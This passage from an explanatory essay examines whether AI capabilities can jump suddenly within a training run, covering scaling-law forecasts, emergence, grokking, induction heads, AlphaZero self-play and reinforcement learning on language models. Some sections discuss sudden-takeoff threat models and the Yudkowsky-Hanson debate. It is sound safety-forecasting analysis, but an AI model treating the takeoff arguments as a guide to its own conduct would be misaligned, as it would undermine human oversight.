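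Outsiders can inspect a newer test by Marin, a team that develops models in public. Marin trained a series of models called Delphi and registered its forecast for the largest one in advance. That model has 25 billion weights and took 10^23 FLOP to train, about a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of a smaller model in the series, the forecast used 1/300 as much computing power as the run itself and came within 0.2% of the final loss. For a loss near 2, that is an error of about 0.004, or roughly a tenth of the generation gaps above.

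Forecasts like these take more care than a smooth curve suggests. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) blamed researchers' frequent failure to find scaling laws in small models on poor tuning of settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no law. With 64 they saw a clear but imprecise one, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models were easier to tune, as the share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. Even so, they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found the same weakness in DeepMind's formula, which described the full set of runs well but predicted larger runs from smaller ones less accurately as the gap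 in computing power grew.

A scaling law also holds only for a given training recipe. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times the computing power to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Much of the field did roughly that until DeepMind showed that it was wasteful. On the corrected formula, Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher was equivalent to having about 2.3 times the computing power. A forecaster who trusted the old curve would have missed this gain, though it amounts to only about six months of growth in computing power at Epoch's rate. Reinforcement learning is a bigger change of recipe, and the formula does not cover it.

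### Why loss does not show which skills will appear

A sudden gain in one skill may barely change the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a skill, and learning it raises the probability the model assigns to those tokens from 1% to 50%. The loss on each of those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.69, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0004, a tenth of the error in Marin's forecast.

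We can still infer a good deal about a model's abilities from its loss. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities at equal loss, even when their sizes and designs differ. If we know what one model can do at a loss of 2.0, the next model trained on that data can probably do much the same when it reaches 2.0. But when a run takes loss below the previous record, there is no earlier model to compare it with.

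Several of the best-known surprises were skills that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums and multiplications until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, but models trained with 3 to 5×10^23 FLOP did much better.

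Another example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and was trained with about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, later scored well above chance, so a bigger model was enough.

However, the data are too sparse to establish that the jumps are as sharp as they look. The nearest model below PaLM on Wei and colleagues' chart was Chinchilla, which used about a fifth as much computing power and did no better than chance. At Epoch's rate, computing power takes a year to grow fivefold, so the steep line between the two models could represent a climb that takes longer than a nine-month run.

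Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, it gets all *L* digits right with probability *p*^*L*. For a five-digit answer, raising *p* from 50% to 90% lifts the score from 3% to 59%. When they rescored GPT-3's sums by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using more test questions, they also found that even the smaller models had been scoring slightly above chance.

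"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined the abilities that others had described as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the cases appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which give no partial credit. The paper also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

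Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer improved in small models while the score stayed flat. But they doubted that scoring explained everything, because it didn't account for every classification task. Other scientists similarly told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer's work did not fully dispel the notion of emergence.

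### A task with 500 steps

Harsh scoring is often the scoring that matters. If an AI agent has to take 500 steps to complete a project and one serious mistake ruins it, the owner gets nothing for the 499 steps that went well. The same arithmetic then produces a real jump in usefulness:

| Success per step | Success on a 50-step task | Success on a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 0.004% |
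| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 99.8% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |

Raising the success rate per step by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, takes the 500-step task from almost certain failure to success more often than not. The average number of mistakes falls from five per attempt to one every two attempts.

Someone who measured only success on the whole 500-step task would have little warning. At 99% success per step, 100 attempts at the task have about an even chance of all failing. Measuring success on individual steps would let them calculate the whole curve. Shorter tasks would work nearly as well, because a 500-step task is ten 50-step tasks in a row. A model that succeeds on 61% of the 50-step tasks should succeed on about 0.61^10, or 0.7%, of the 500-step tasks.

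How quickly the jump arrives depends on how fast the error rate falls. If the error rate is the same at every step, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate is inversely proportional to it. If task length grows fourfold a year, as Boaz Barak described, the error rate falls tenfold in about 20 months. Nine months at this pace would raise success on the 500-step task from 0.7% to 17%. That is a large change for one run, but gradual enough to follow from checkpoint to checkpoint. Tasks of different lengths would also improve at different times. When success on the 500-step task reaches 61%, success on a 5,000-step task would still be 0.7%.

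All this assumes that every step is equally risky and that mistakes are independent, but neither is quite true. If a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 2% of the steps wrong on the other half, its average success per step is still 99%, but it completes about 50% of the 500-step tasks instead of 0.7%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models errors as compounding at a rate that depends on how strongly the tokens in an answer are related. It also concludes that each task has a limit on reliability that no model can exceed, however large. If that limit were 99.5% per step and mistakes were independent, success on a 500-step task could not exceed about 8%.

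Agents can also correct themselves. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps still go wrong, and its success rate on the 500-step task goes back to 61%. Better checking could therefore bring the whole improvement without further training, for instance if engineers gave a finished model a good set of automatic tests. To forecast performance on long tasks, researchers need to measure how often single steps fail, whether failures cluster, and how many the model repairs. They also need to identify the steps that matter, which is easy for a sum, where the steps are the digits, and much harder for a research project.

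### Forecasting test scores

OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. Most were close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method works only if smaller models solve each problem at least occasionally, so it can't predict performance on problems that only the new model can solve.

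Marin avoids some of this difficulty by forecasting in two steps. It first predicts how much probability a model will give to correct answers, which changes smoothly with computing power. It then converts that probability into a test score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other models. Below about 10^21 FLOP, Delphi models score close to chance on the tests, but the probabilities they give to correct answers are already improving. Schaeffer and colleagues described this hidden progress, and Marin uses it as an early signal.

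Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that raises its probability for the right answer from 2% to 4% can still go from right to wrong if its probability for another option rises from 1% to 5%. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in five families of models on twelve tests. On a typical science test, the model's raw log-probability for the right answer tracked computing power closely for about 90% of the questions. When the team compared the right answer with the other options, the share of questions with a close relationship to computing power fell to about 40%.

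On many tests, researchers have not found a simple trend to extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On others, scores moved erratically, got worse with scale, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Results also depended on details of the set-up. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. These results suggest that scores on single tests are hard to forecast precisely, but most of them are not evidence of jumps.

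More flexible methods are more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of publicly released checkpoints and used it to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The network also worked on model families that were not in its training data. It forecasts from the accuracies a model has already reached, so it is more useful to a developer testing checkpoints during a run than to someone trying to predict a skill that no model has yet shown.

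### Chance differences between runs

Two runs with the same design and data can still end differently, because each starts from different random weights and may see the data in a different order. Programmers control both with a number called the random seed. Most scaling studies include only one model per size, so their results can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds on addition problems of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit problems. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result flipped abruptly from failure to success, as it would if the successful share went from 45% to 55%. A researcher who trained one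 model at each size could easily have seen a sharp jump in performance.

The two groups of runs remained when the team replaced all-or-nothing scores with a continuous measure of error, so harsh scoring can't be the only source of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, also lists these split results among the discontinuities that smoother scores do not remove. The addition experiments showed one truly sudden change with model size. No model below a minimum size learned the general method, but a few just above it did. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a developer who trained many small models could have spotted the ability early.

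The point in training at which a skill appears also varies between runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a public model, with ten random seeds for each. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten models did at each of the two largest sizes. The skill appeared abruptly and at a different point in each run, though earlier on average in larger models. The largest models had only 410 million weights, and nobody repeats a frontier run dozens of times, so it is uncertain how much this variation matters at the frontier. For a skill near its threshold, forecasters may be able to give only a probability.

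Such randomness mostly averages out across many skills. If a thousand skills appeared independently, each with a 50% chance of having been learned by the middle of a run, the model would have between about 470 and 530 of them at that point in 19 runs out of 20. For general ability to jump, many skills would have to depend on the same thing that the model had not yet learned.

MMLU provides a small example. Its 57 subjects have little in common, but a model can't score on any of them without one shared skill, answering multiple-choice questions in the required format. Zhao and colleagues partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it each time on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero because they couldn't handle the format. At 10%, one group still failed while another scored at least as well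 as guessing. Above 20%, every version scored at least that well. A larger version of the model learned the format reliably from the 10% mixture.

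## Skills that networks learn abruptly during training

A network can also learn a skill suddenly within a single run, while its size, data and training method stay the same. The best-known experiments on this are from 2022 and 2023. Most used networks that are tiny by today's standards, which let researchers examine the networks' internal workings and find out what had been changing before the sudden improvement.

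### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*. They used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 400,000 weights. One learned division in a system of arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 to 96. They trained it on half of the possible problems and tested it on the rest. It got almost all of the training problems right within 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). But it did very poorly on the unseen problems until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to master them.

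The climb looks sudden on the chart of this result partly because the time axis is logarithmic. Counted in steps, it may have taken up as much as nine-tenths of the run. The long wait is more striking, and it depended heavily on the amount of data. On another task, when networks trained on 25 to 30% of the examples, removing another 1% of all the examples made the typical wait 40 to 50% longer.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens during such a wait. The researchers trained a single-layer network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 60 + 70 makes 17, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The finished network turned each number into an angle, added the angles and converted the result back into a number, using five frequencies at once. It did no better than guessing when the researchers removed those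 five frequencies from its output, and its loss fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

Knowing the method, they could look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints. They counted training in epochs, or passes through the data:

| Epochs | Inside the network | Score on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorises the training sums | Low |
| 1,400–9,400 | Gradually builds the geometric method | Still low |
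| 9,400–14,000 | Loses the memorised answers | Rises suddenly to nearly 100% |

The change depended on weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. The geometric method needs smaller weights than a memorised list, so weight decay favoured it. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked.

Grokking also depends on showing a network the same few examples thousands of times, which is very different from pretraining a language model. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and could make it disappear in arithmetic, so it isn't a fixed property of any type of data. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that no study has yet shown that the numerical findings carry over to large-scale pretraining.

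### How progress stays hidden

Networks can also get stuck and then improve suddenly when they have nothing to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on new random strings of bits at every step. The networks had to predict whether the number of 1s in a few secret positions was odd or even. If three positions out of 50 count, there are 19,600 possible sets. A network that has found only two of the three still does no better than chance, because the third changes the answer half the time.

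Most of the networks scored near chance for a long time and then quickly reached a perfect score. Their weights had been moving towards the answer throughout. If training had been a blind search, some networks would have finished early by luck, but in a million trials none finished much sooner than the typical one.

The team analysed a simplified network in which the weight on each secret position grows at a rate equal to the product of the weights on the others. If there are three positions with equal weights *w*, then *w* grows at a rate of *w*². Starting from 0.1, this gives *w* = 1/(10 − *t*) at time *t*:

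| Time | Strength of each part | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

If the network's performance depends on the product, that performance stays below 1% of its final level for more than half of this time, and seven-eighths of the improvement comes in the last ninth of the time. Barak and colleagues proved that as the problem gets bigger, the share of training time that the simplified network spends with an error rate of at least 49% approaches 100%.

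Any circuit, meaning a group of weights that do a job together, can form abruptly. Training strengthens part of a circuit only if that lowers the loss. While the other parts are weak, strengthening one part barely lowers the loss, so they all grow slowly. As they grow, each makes the others more useful, and growth speeds up. Performance improves noticeably only once all the parts are fairly strong.

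Someone who knows what to measure may still be able to predict this kind of jump. In the example, the reciprocal of *w* falls in a straight line, from 10 at the start to 5 at time 5 and 1 at time 9, much like the readings from Fermi's uranium pile. Someone who measured *w* would know by the halfway point when the jump would come, but could not have learned this from test scores alone.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) tested this sort of explanation by interfering with networks during training. They trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, which requires finding the right two numbers for each sum. Transformers do this with attention, a mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely moved, but the share of attention on the right numbers was already rising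 towards almost 80%.

Multiplying the attention on the right numbers by ten shortened the plateau, and cutting it to a half or a fifth lengthened it. The plateau almost vanished when new networks were given the attention settings of a fully trained one. Copying other parts of the trained network instead made little difference, so the bottleneck was learning which numbers to attend to.

### Jumps in language models

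The best-studied jump in language models involves a circuit of two attention heads, units that copy information from one token to another. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 transformers at different stages of training. A head in an early layer labels each token with the token before it. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, finds a token whose label matches the current token and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a story, the two heads together raise the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs", which neither can do alone.

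The researchers measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which shows how well a model uses what came earlier. The difference was less than 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of the run. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for a large model is 1 to 2% of the way through training. The change was visible as a small bump in the overall loss.

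One-layer models can't form induction heads, and their ability to use earlier text never jumped. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models did make the jump, and deeper models made it sooner. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced their ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads formed when the jump happened, and the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints from each run. They warned that both changes might have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine the work of different layers.

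Later work filled part of this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing the induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. On made-up sequences of tokens, the two smaller models dropped to chance and the largest did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long. The timing is less predictable in full language models, as the chance differences between Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia runs showed.

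BERT, a 12-layer language model that fills in missing words, also learned grammar abruptly. When Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained it for *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), its loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. As the drop began, some attention heads abruptly started to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both changes were still abrupt when the team used continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring had not produced them.

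Chen and colleagues then trained other copies with a penalty for making these links. After 100,000 steps, the penalised models preferred the correct sentence in 67% of pairs, compared with 74% for normal models, and their accuracy had shown no clear jump. Guessing would give 50%, so the penalised models had still learned a good deal of grammar in other ways, which shows that a missing component doesn't always block everything that normally depends on it.

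Checkpoints of public models show that larger networks go through early stages similar to those of small ones. Gopalani and Hu found that during a plateau, their small transformers tended to repeat the same output, and the internal states for different tokens became nearly identical. The same signs appeared early in the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights and of OLMo-2, which has 7 billion. On a scale where 1 means the states point in the same direction, OLMo-2 scored 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. This is evidence of a shared starting phase, but it doesn't show that important skills arrive suddenly later in the run.

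Barez and colleagues also describe POLCA, a 2026 method that groups training examples whose losses fall in similar ways. Researchers have used it to find concepts that models learned abruptly without visibly changing the overall loss. So language models do learn some things abruptly, and the jumps are not only a result of how researchers score the models. But researchers have worked out the full mechanism only in very small networks, and the best-known jumps in language models came in the first few per cent of training. Public checkpoints also come mostly from models much smaller than those at the frontier.

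### Whether small jumps add up to a large one

If a network learns many skills suddenly but at different times, its average performance can still improve smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues suggested in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that scaling laws arise this way. In their model, a network learns each skill abruptly, starting with the skills that are useful most often. If the *k*th skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), then after the network has learned *n* skills, its remaining avoidable loss is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α, the kind of smooth curve that scaling laws describe.

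In one experiment, a network learned 500 odd-or-even problems, some of which came up far more often than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

The model also implies that a network can learn many skills late in a run with little effect on the loss. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 from the Pythia models. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, a network learns about 47% of its skills in the second half of a run, but these reduce the avoidable loss by only about 5%. Skills that rarely help to predict text could still matter a great deal to users.

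It is uncertain how well this describes real language models. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting each of those tokens draws on several skills, though they acknowledge that learning might simply be gradual. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar spread of skills from the structure of data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which networks trained with some common methods learn new skills at regular intervals. This model seems to match published scaling laws better in one respect.

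A network's overall test score can rise smoothly even if it learns every skill abruptly. Suppose a network learns 10,000 equally important skills during a nine-month run, each one suddenly and at a random time. It would learn about 256 skills a week on average, and between about 225 and 287 in 19 weeks out of 20. Its score on a test that covered every skill would rise by roughly 2.6 percentage points a week, with no visible jumps.

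Now suppose that a third of these skills also need one component that the network doesn't have. It learns everything else they require at the usual rate, but can't use any of them until the component arrives. The size of the jump depends on when that happens:

| Month in which the component arrives | Score just before | Score just after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 11% |
| 3 | 22% | 33% |
| 6 | 44% | 67% |
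| 9 | 67% | 100% |

In month 6, the score suddenly rises by as much as it did over the previous three months. The component releases progress that had already built up, so it has a large effect only if it arrives late.

A jump like this could also happen in a run that only reproduces earlier models' abilities. A new model matches its predecessor's loss well before its run ends, and by then it would probably have its predecessor's components. To suddenly surpass every existing model, it would need a component that none of them had, and many other skills would have to be almost ready.

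Michaud's model gives a reason to doubt that such a component would arrive late. If a third of all skills depend on it, it is useful very often, and in the model the most useful components are learned first. Induction heads fit this pattern, since they help with many kinds of text and form near the start of training. But the odd-or-even problems show that usefulness isn't the only thing that affects timing. With 50 positions, raising the number of secret positions from three to four increases the number of possible sets from 19,600 to 230,300. A very useful component could therefore arrive late if it has many parts that do nothing on their own.

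Some people see sudden learning as a reason to expect a sudden takeoff. They argue that general ability improves unevenly, because a powerful new idea can bring rapid progress throughout a field. They think an improvement in how a mind works could do this in every field at once. They conclude that if a takeoff begins when general ability passes a certain threshold, there is a high chance that a small amount of extra training will cross it.

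General ability could jump in the way the shared-component example describes, and the experiments don't rule it out. But how likely that is depends on how many skills share a missing component and how close the model is to the threshold, and nobody has measured either for a frontier model. Michaud and colleagues treated skills as independent, but say it might make more sense to treat some as depending on others. Grokking is weak evidence for a jump in general ability, because those networks learned only one narrow task. Induction heads are better evidence, but they appeared when the models could do very little else.

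### Internal warning signs

In several of these experiments, the network changed internally well before its performance improved. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the geometric method had been forming for about 8,000 epochs before the score on unseen sums rose sharply. However, they found the method by studying the finished network, and they needed that network's five frequencies to measure progress in the earlier checkpoints. They also say they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen. Chen and colleagues knew to look for links between words because others had already found them in finished models.

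Some measures don't require knowing the answer. Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values, which distinguished networks making hidden progress from networks training on noise. This kind of measure can show that a network is learning something, but not what the new skill will be. Another measure, the local learning coefficient, estimates how much the weights can change without raising the loss much. It has shifted at the same time as known stages of development, but Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used it to predict a jump. They say that nearly all the evidence that measurements inside networks can give early warning comes from studying completed runs.

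Researchers who monitor only individual parts of a network could also miss a jump. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually came to act like induction heads. No single head changed abruptly, but together they produced a sharp improvement.

Researchers have had more success predicting specific skills from the behaviour of smaller models. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which researchers give small models extra training on a task, which makes the skill appear in less capable models than usual. By measuring how this effect varies with the amount of extra training, they can predict whether the skill will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, that is about ten months ahead, or roughly one generation of models. But someone first has to choose the skill and devise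 a test for it, so the method gives little protection against skills nobody has thought of.

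## How far reinforcement learning and self-play can carry one run

The largest gains on record within a single run come from reinforcement learning. In 2017 two DeepMind programs went from random moves to superhuman play in hours or days, and language models have since made large gains with similar methods.

### Self-play in Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both started with random weights and knew only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero's network, which takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. Training repeats a short cycle:

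1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it explores many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that lead to promising positions or that it has seldom tried.
2. It picks its move according to how often the search visited each option.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

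This works because the search looks further ahead than the network. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 60% of its time on it. Training moves the network's probability towards 60%, and the improved network then guides a better search. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the program keeps winning about half its games and always has useful practice.

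AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. According to the blog post *More AI Self Training Victories* (2017), it played nearly five million games against itself, then beat an earlier version that had learned from human games by 100 games to none. AlphaZero was faster still:

| Game | Program it overtook | Training time needed | Final match (won–drawn–lost) | Elo lead implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 28–72–0 | 100 |
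| Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 90–2–8 | 402 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 60–0–40, against AlphaGo Zero | 70 |

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to play the games and 64 newer ones to adjust the weights. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the chess run at about 44 million games in nine hours. A single TPU would have needed about five years to play that many games, and a person playing ten a day would need about 12,000 years.

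AlphaZero made most of its gains in chess early in training. It went from random play to overtaking Stockfish in 300,000 training steps, and after another 400,000 its lead was only about 100 Elo points. (Draws are common in top-level chess, which makes Elo gaps smaller.) At the 50 points a year that Andy Jones cited for chess programs, that lead equals about two years of progress. That is a lot for a nine-hour run, but most of AlphaZero's improvement only brought it to a level that other programs had already reached.

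### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the result as evidence for a sudden takeoff in general ability. He and Hanson had earlier debated whether one AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, in exchanges published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). As Yudkowsky recalled it, Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies to matter more than a system's basic design. But AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessors without using centuries of human Go knowledge. Within about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. No AI had redesigned itself along the way, so Yudkowsky concluded that very rapid gains don't require self-improvement. He acknowledged that AlphaGo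 was clearly not a general AI.

Hanson replied that computer scientists have long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He thought the question was how fast one system could improve relative to the rest of the world, across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that the human brain is probably such a combination. One reader suggested that it would favour Yudkowsky's view if AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex.

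Hanson was right about how narrow the programs were. DeepMind used a general training method but trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Language models have since given both men some support. A fairly simple design now handles a huge range of tasks, which counts against Hanson's view, but much of that range comes from human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero didn't need. For a takeoff within one run, a model would need to combine AlphaZero's speed of improvement with a language model's breadth.

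### Training language models on checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-documented attempt to improve a language model in this way. R1-Zero began as an ordinary pretrained model. DeepSeek gave it problems without worked solutions. A simple program checked its answers by comparing the final answer with the correct one in mathematics, or by running tests on code.

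For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. Each attempt gets a reward *r*, in the simplest case 1 if correct and 0 if not. The software then calculates each attempt's advantage, (*r* − mean)/(standard deviation), from the whole group's rewards. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

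DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. In the first version of DeepSeek's report, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The revised version gives 77.9% after 10,400 steps. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. The revised report also shows a jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so the engineers knew when a jump might come.

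*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing power used in pretraining. This weakens the argument that a small amount of extra training can't change a model much. Loss barely changes in the last few per cent of pretraining, but switching to reinforcement learning after pretraining took R1-Zero from failing most AIME problems to solving most of them.

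As with AlphaZero in chess, R1-Zero's gain within the run was much larger than any gain over the best existing system. OpenAI's o1 model, from September 2024, had already scored 74.4% on the same test, and R1-Zero was well behind it at competitive programming.

### Whether the training creates ability

A pretrained model may already be able to solve a problem but seldom do so. If it succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1%, the chance is 72% over 128 attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes such rare successes common, developers can find out which problems the model will learn to solve reliably by giving it many attempts at each before that training begins.

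Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to give correct answers they could already reach. Trained models did better on the first attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses explained little of this. On 24 of 25 hard problems that a pretrained model solved, it reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once.

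Newer results are more mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a model's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the pretrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers is a small sample, since a strategy the pretrained model used 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples. The stronger evidence is from a planning task that the pretrained model almost never solved in a single attempt. Training raised the share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

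Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got consistent gains by combining reinforcement learning with a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they showed a model worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Some of the gain may be due to the teaching, as Yue and colleagues also found that models can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger model.

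In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of a new skill. They invented a small programming language, based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it before. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after training.

So reinforcement learning sometimes creates new abilities, and testing the pretrained model will not always reveal which ones it will gain. Bringing out an existing ability can also matter enormously, because a model that is right once in a hundred attempts is of little use when nobody can tell which attempt is right, and it has almost no chance of completing a task with hundreds of steps.

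For a takeoff, the gains would also have to spread beyond the training problems. Cheng and colleagues trained two different models on the same mathematics problems, and one model improved on many other kinds of task while the other got worse at them. Sun and colleagues' models could handle harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but did badly when a problem needed a different type of solution. These experiments used models with 4 to 32 billion weights and fairly short training, so they are only a rough guide to how frontier models would behave.

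### Long plateaus and rapid gains

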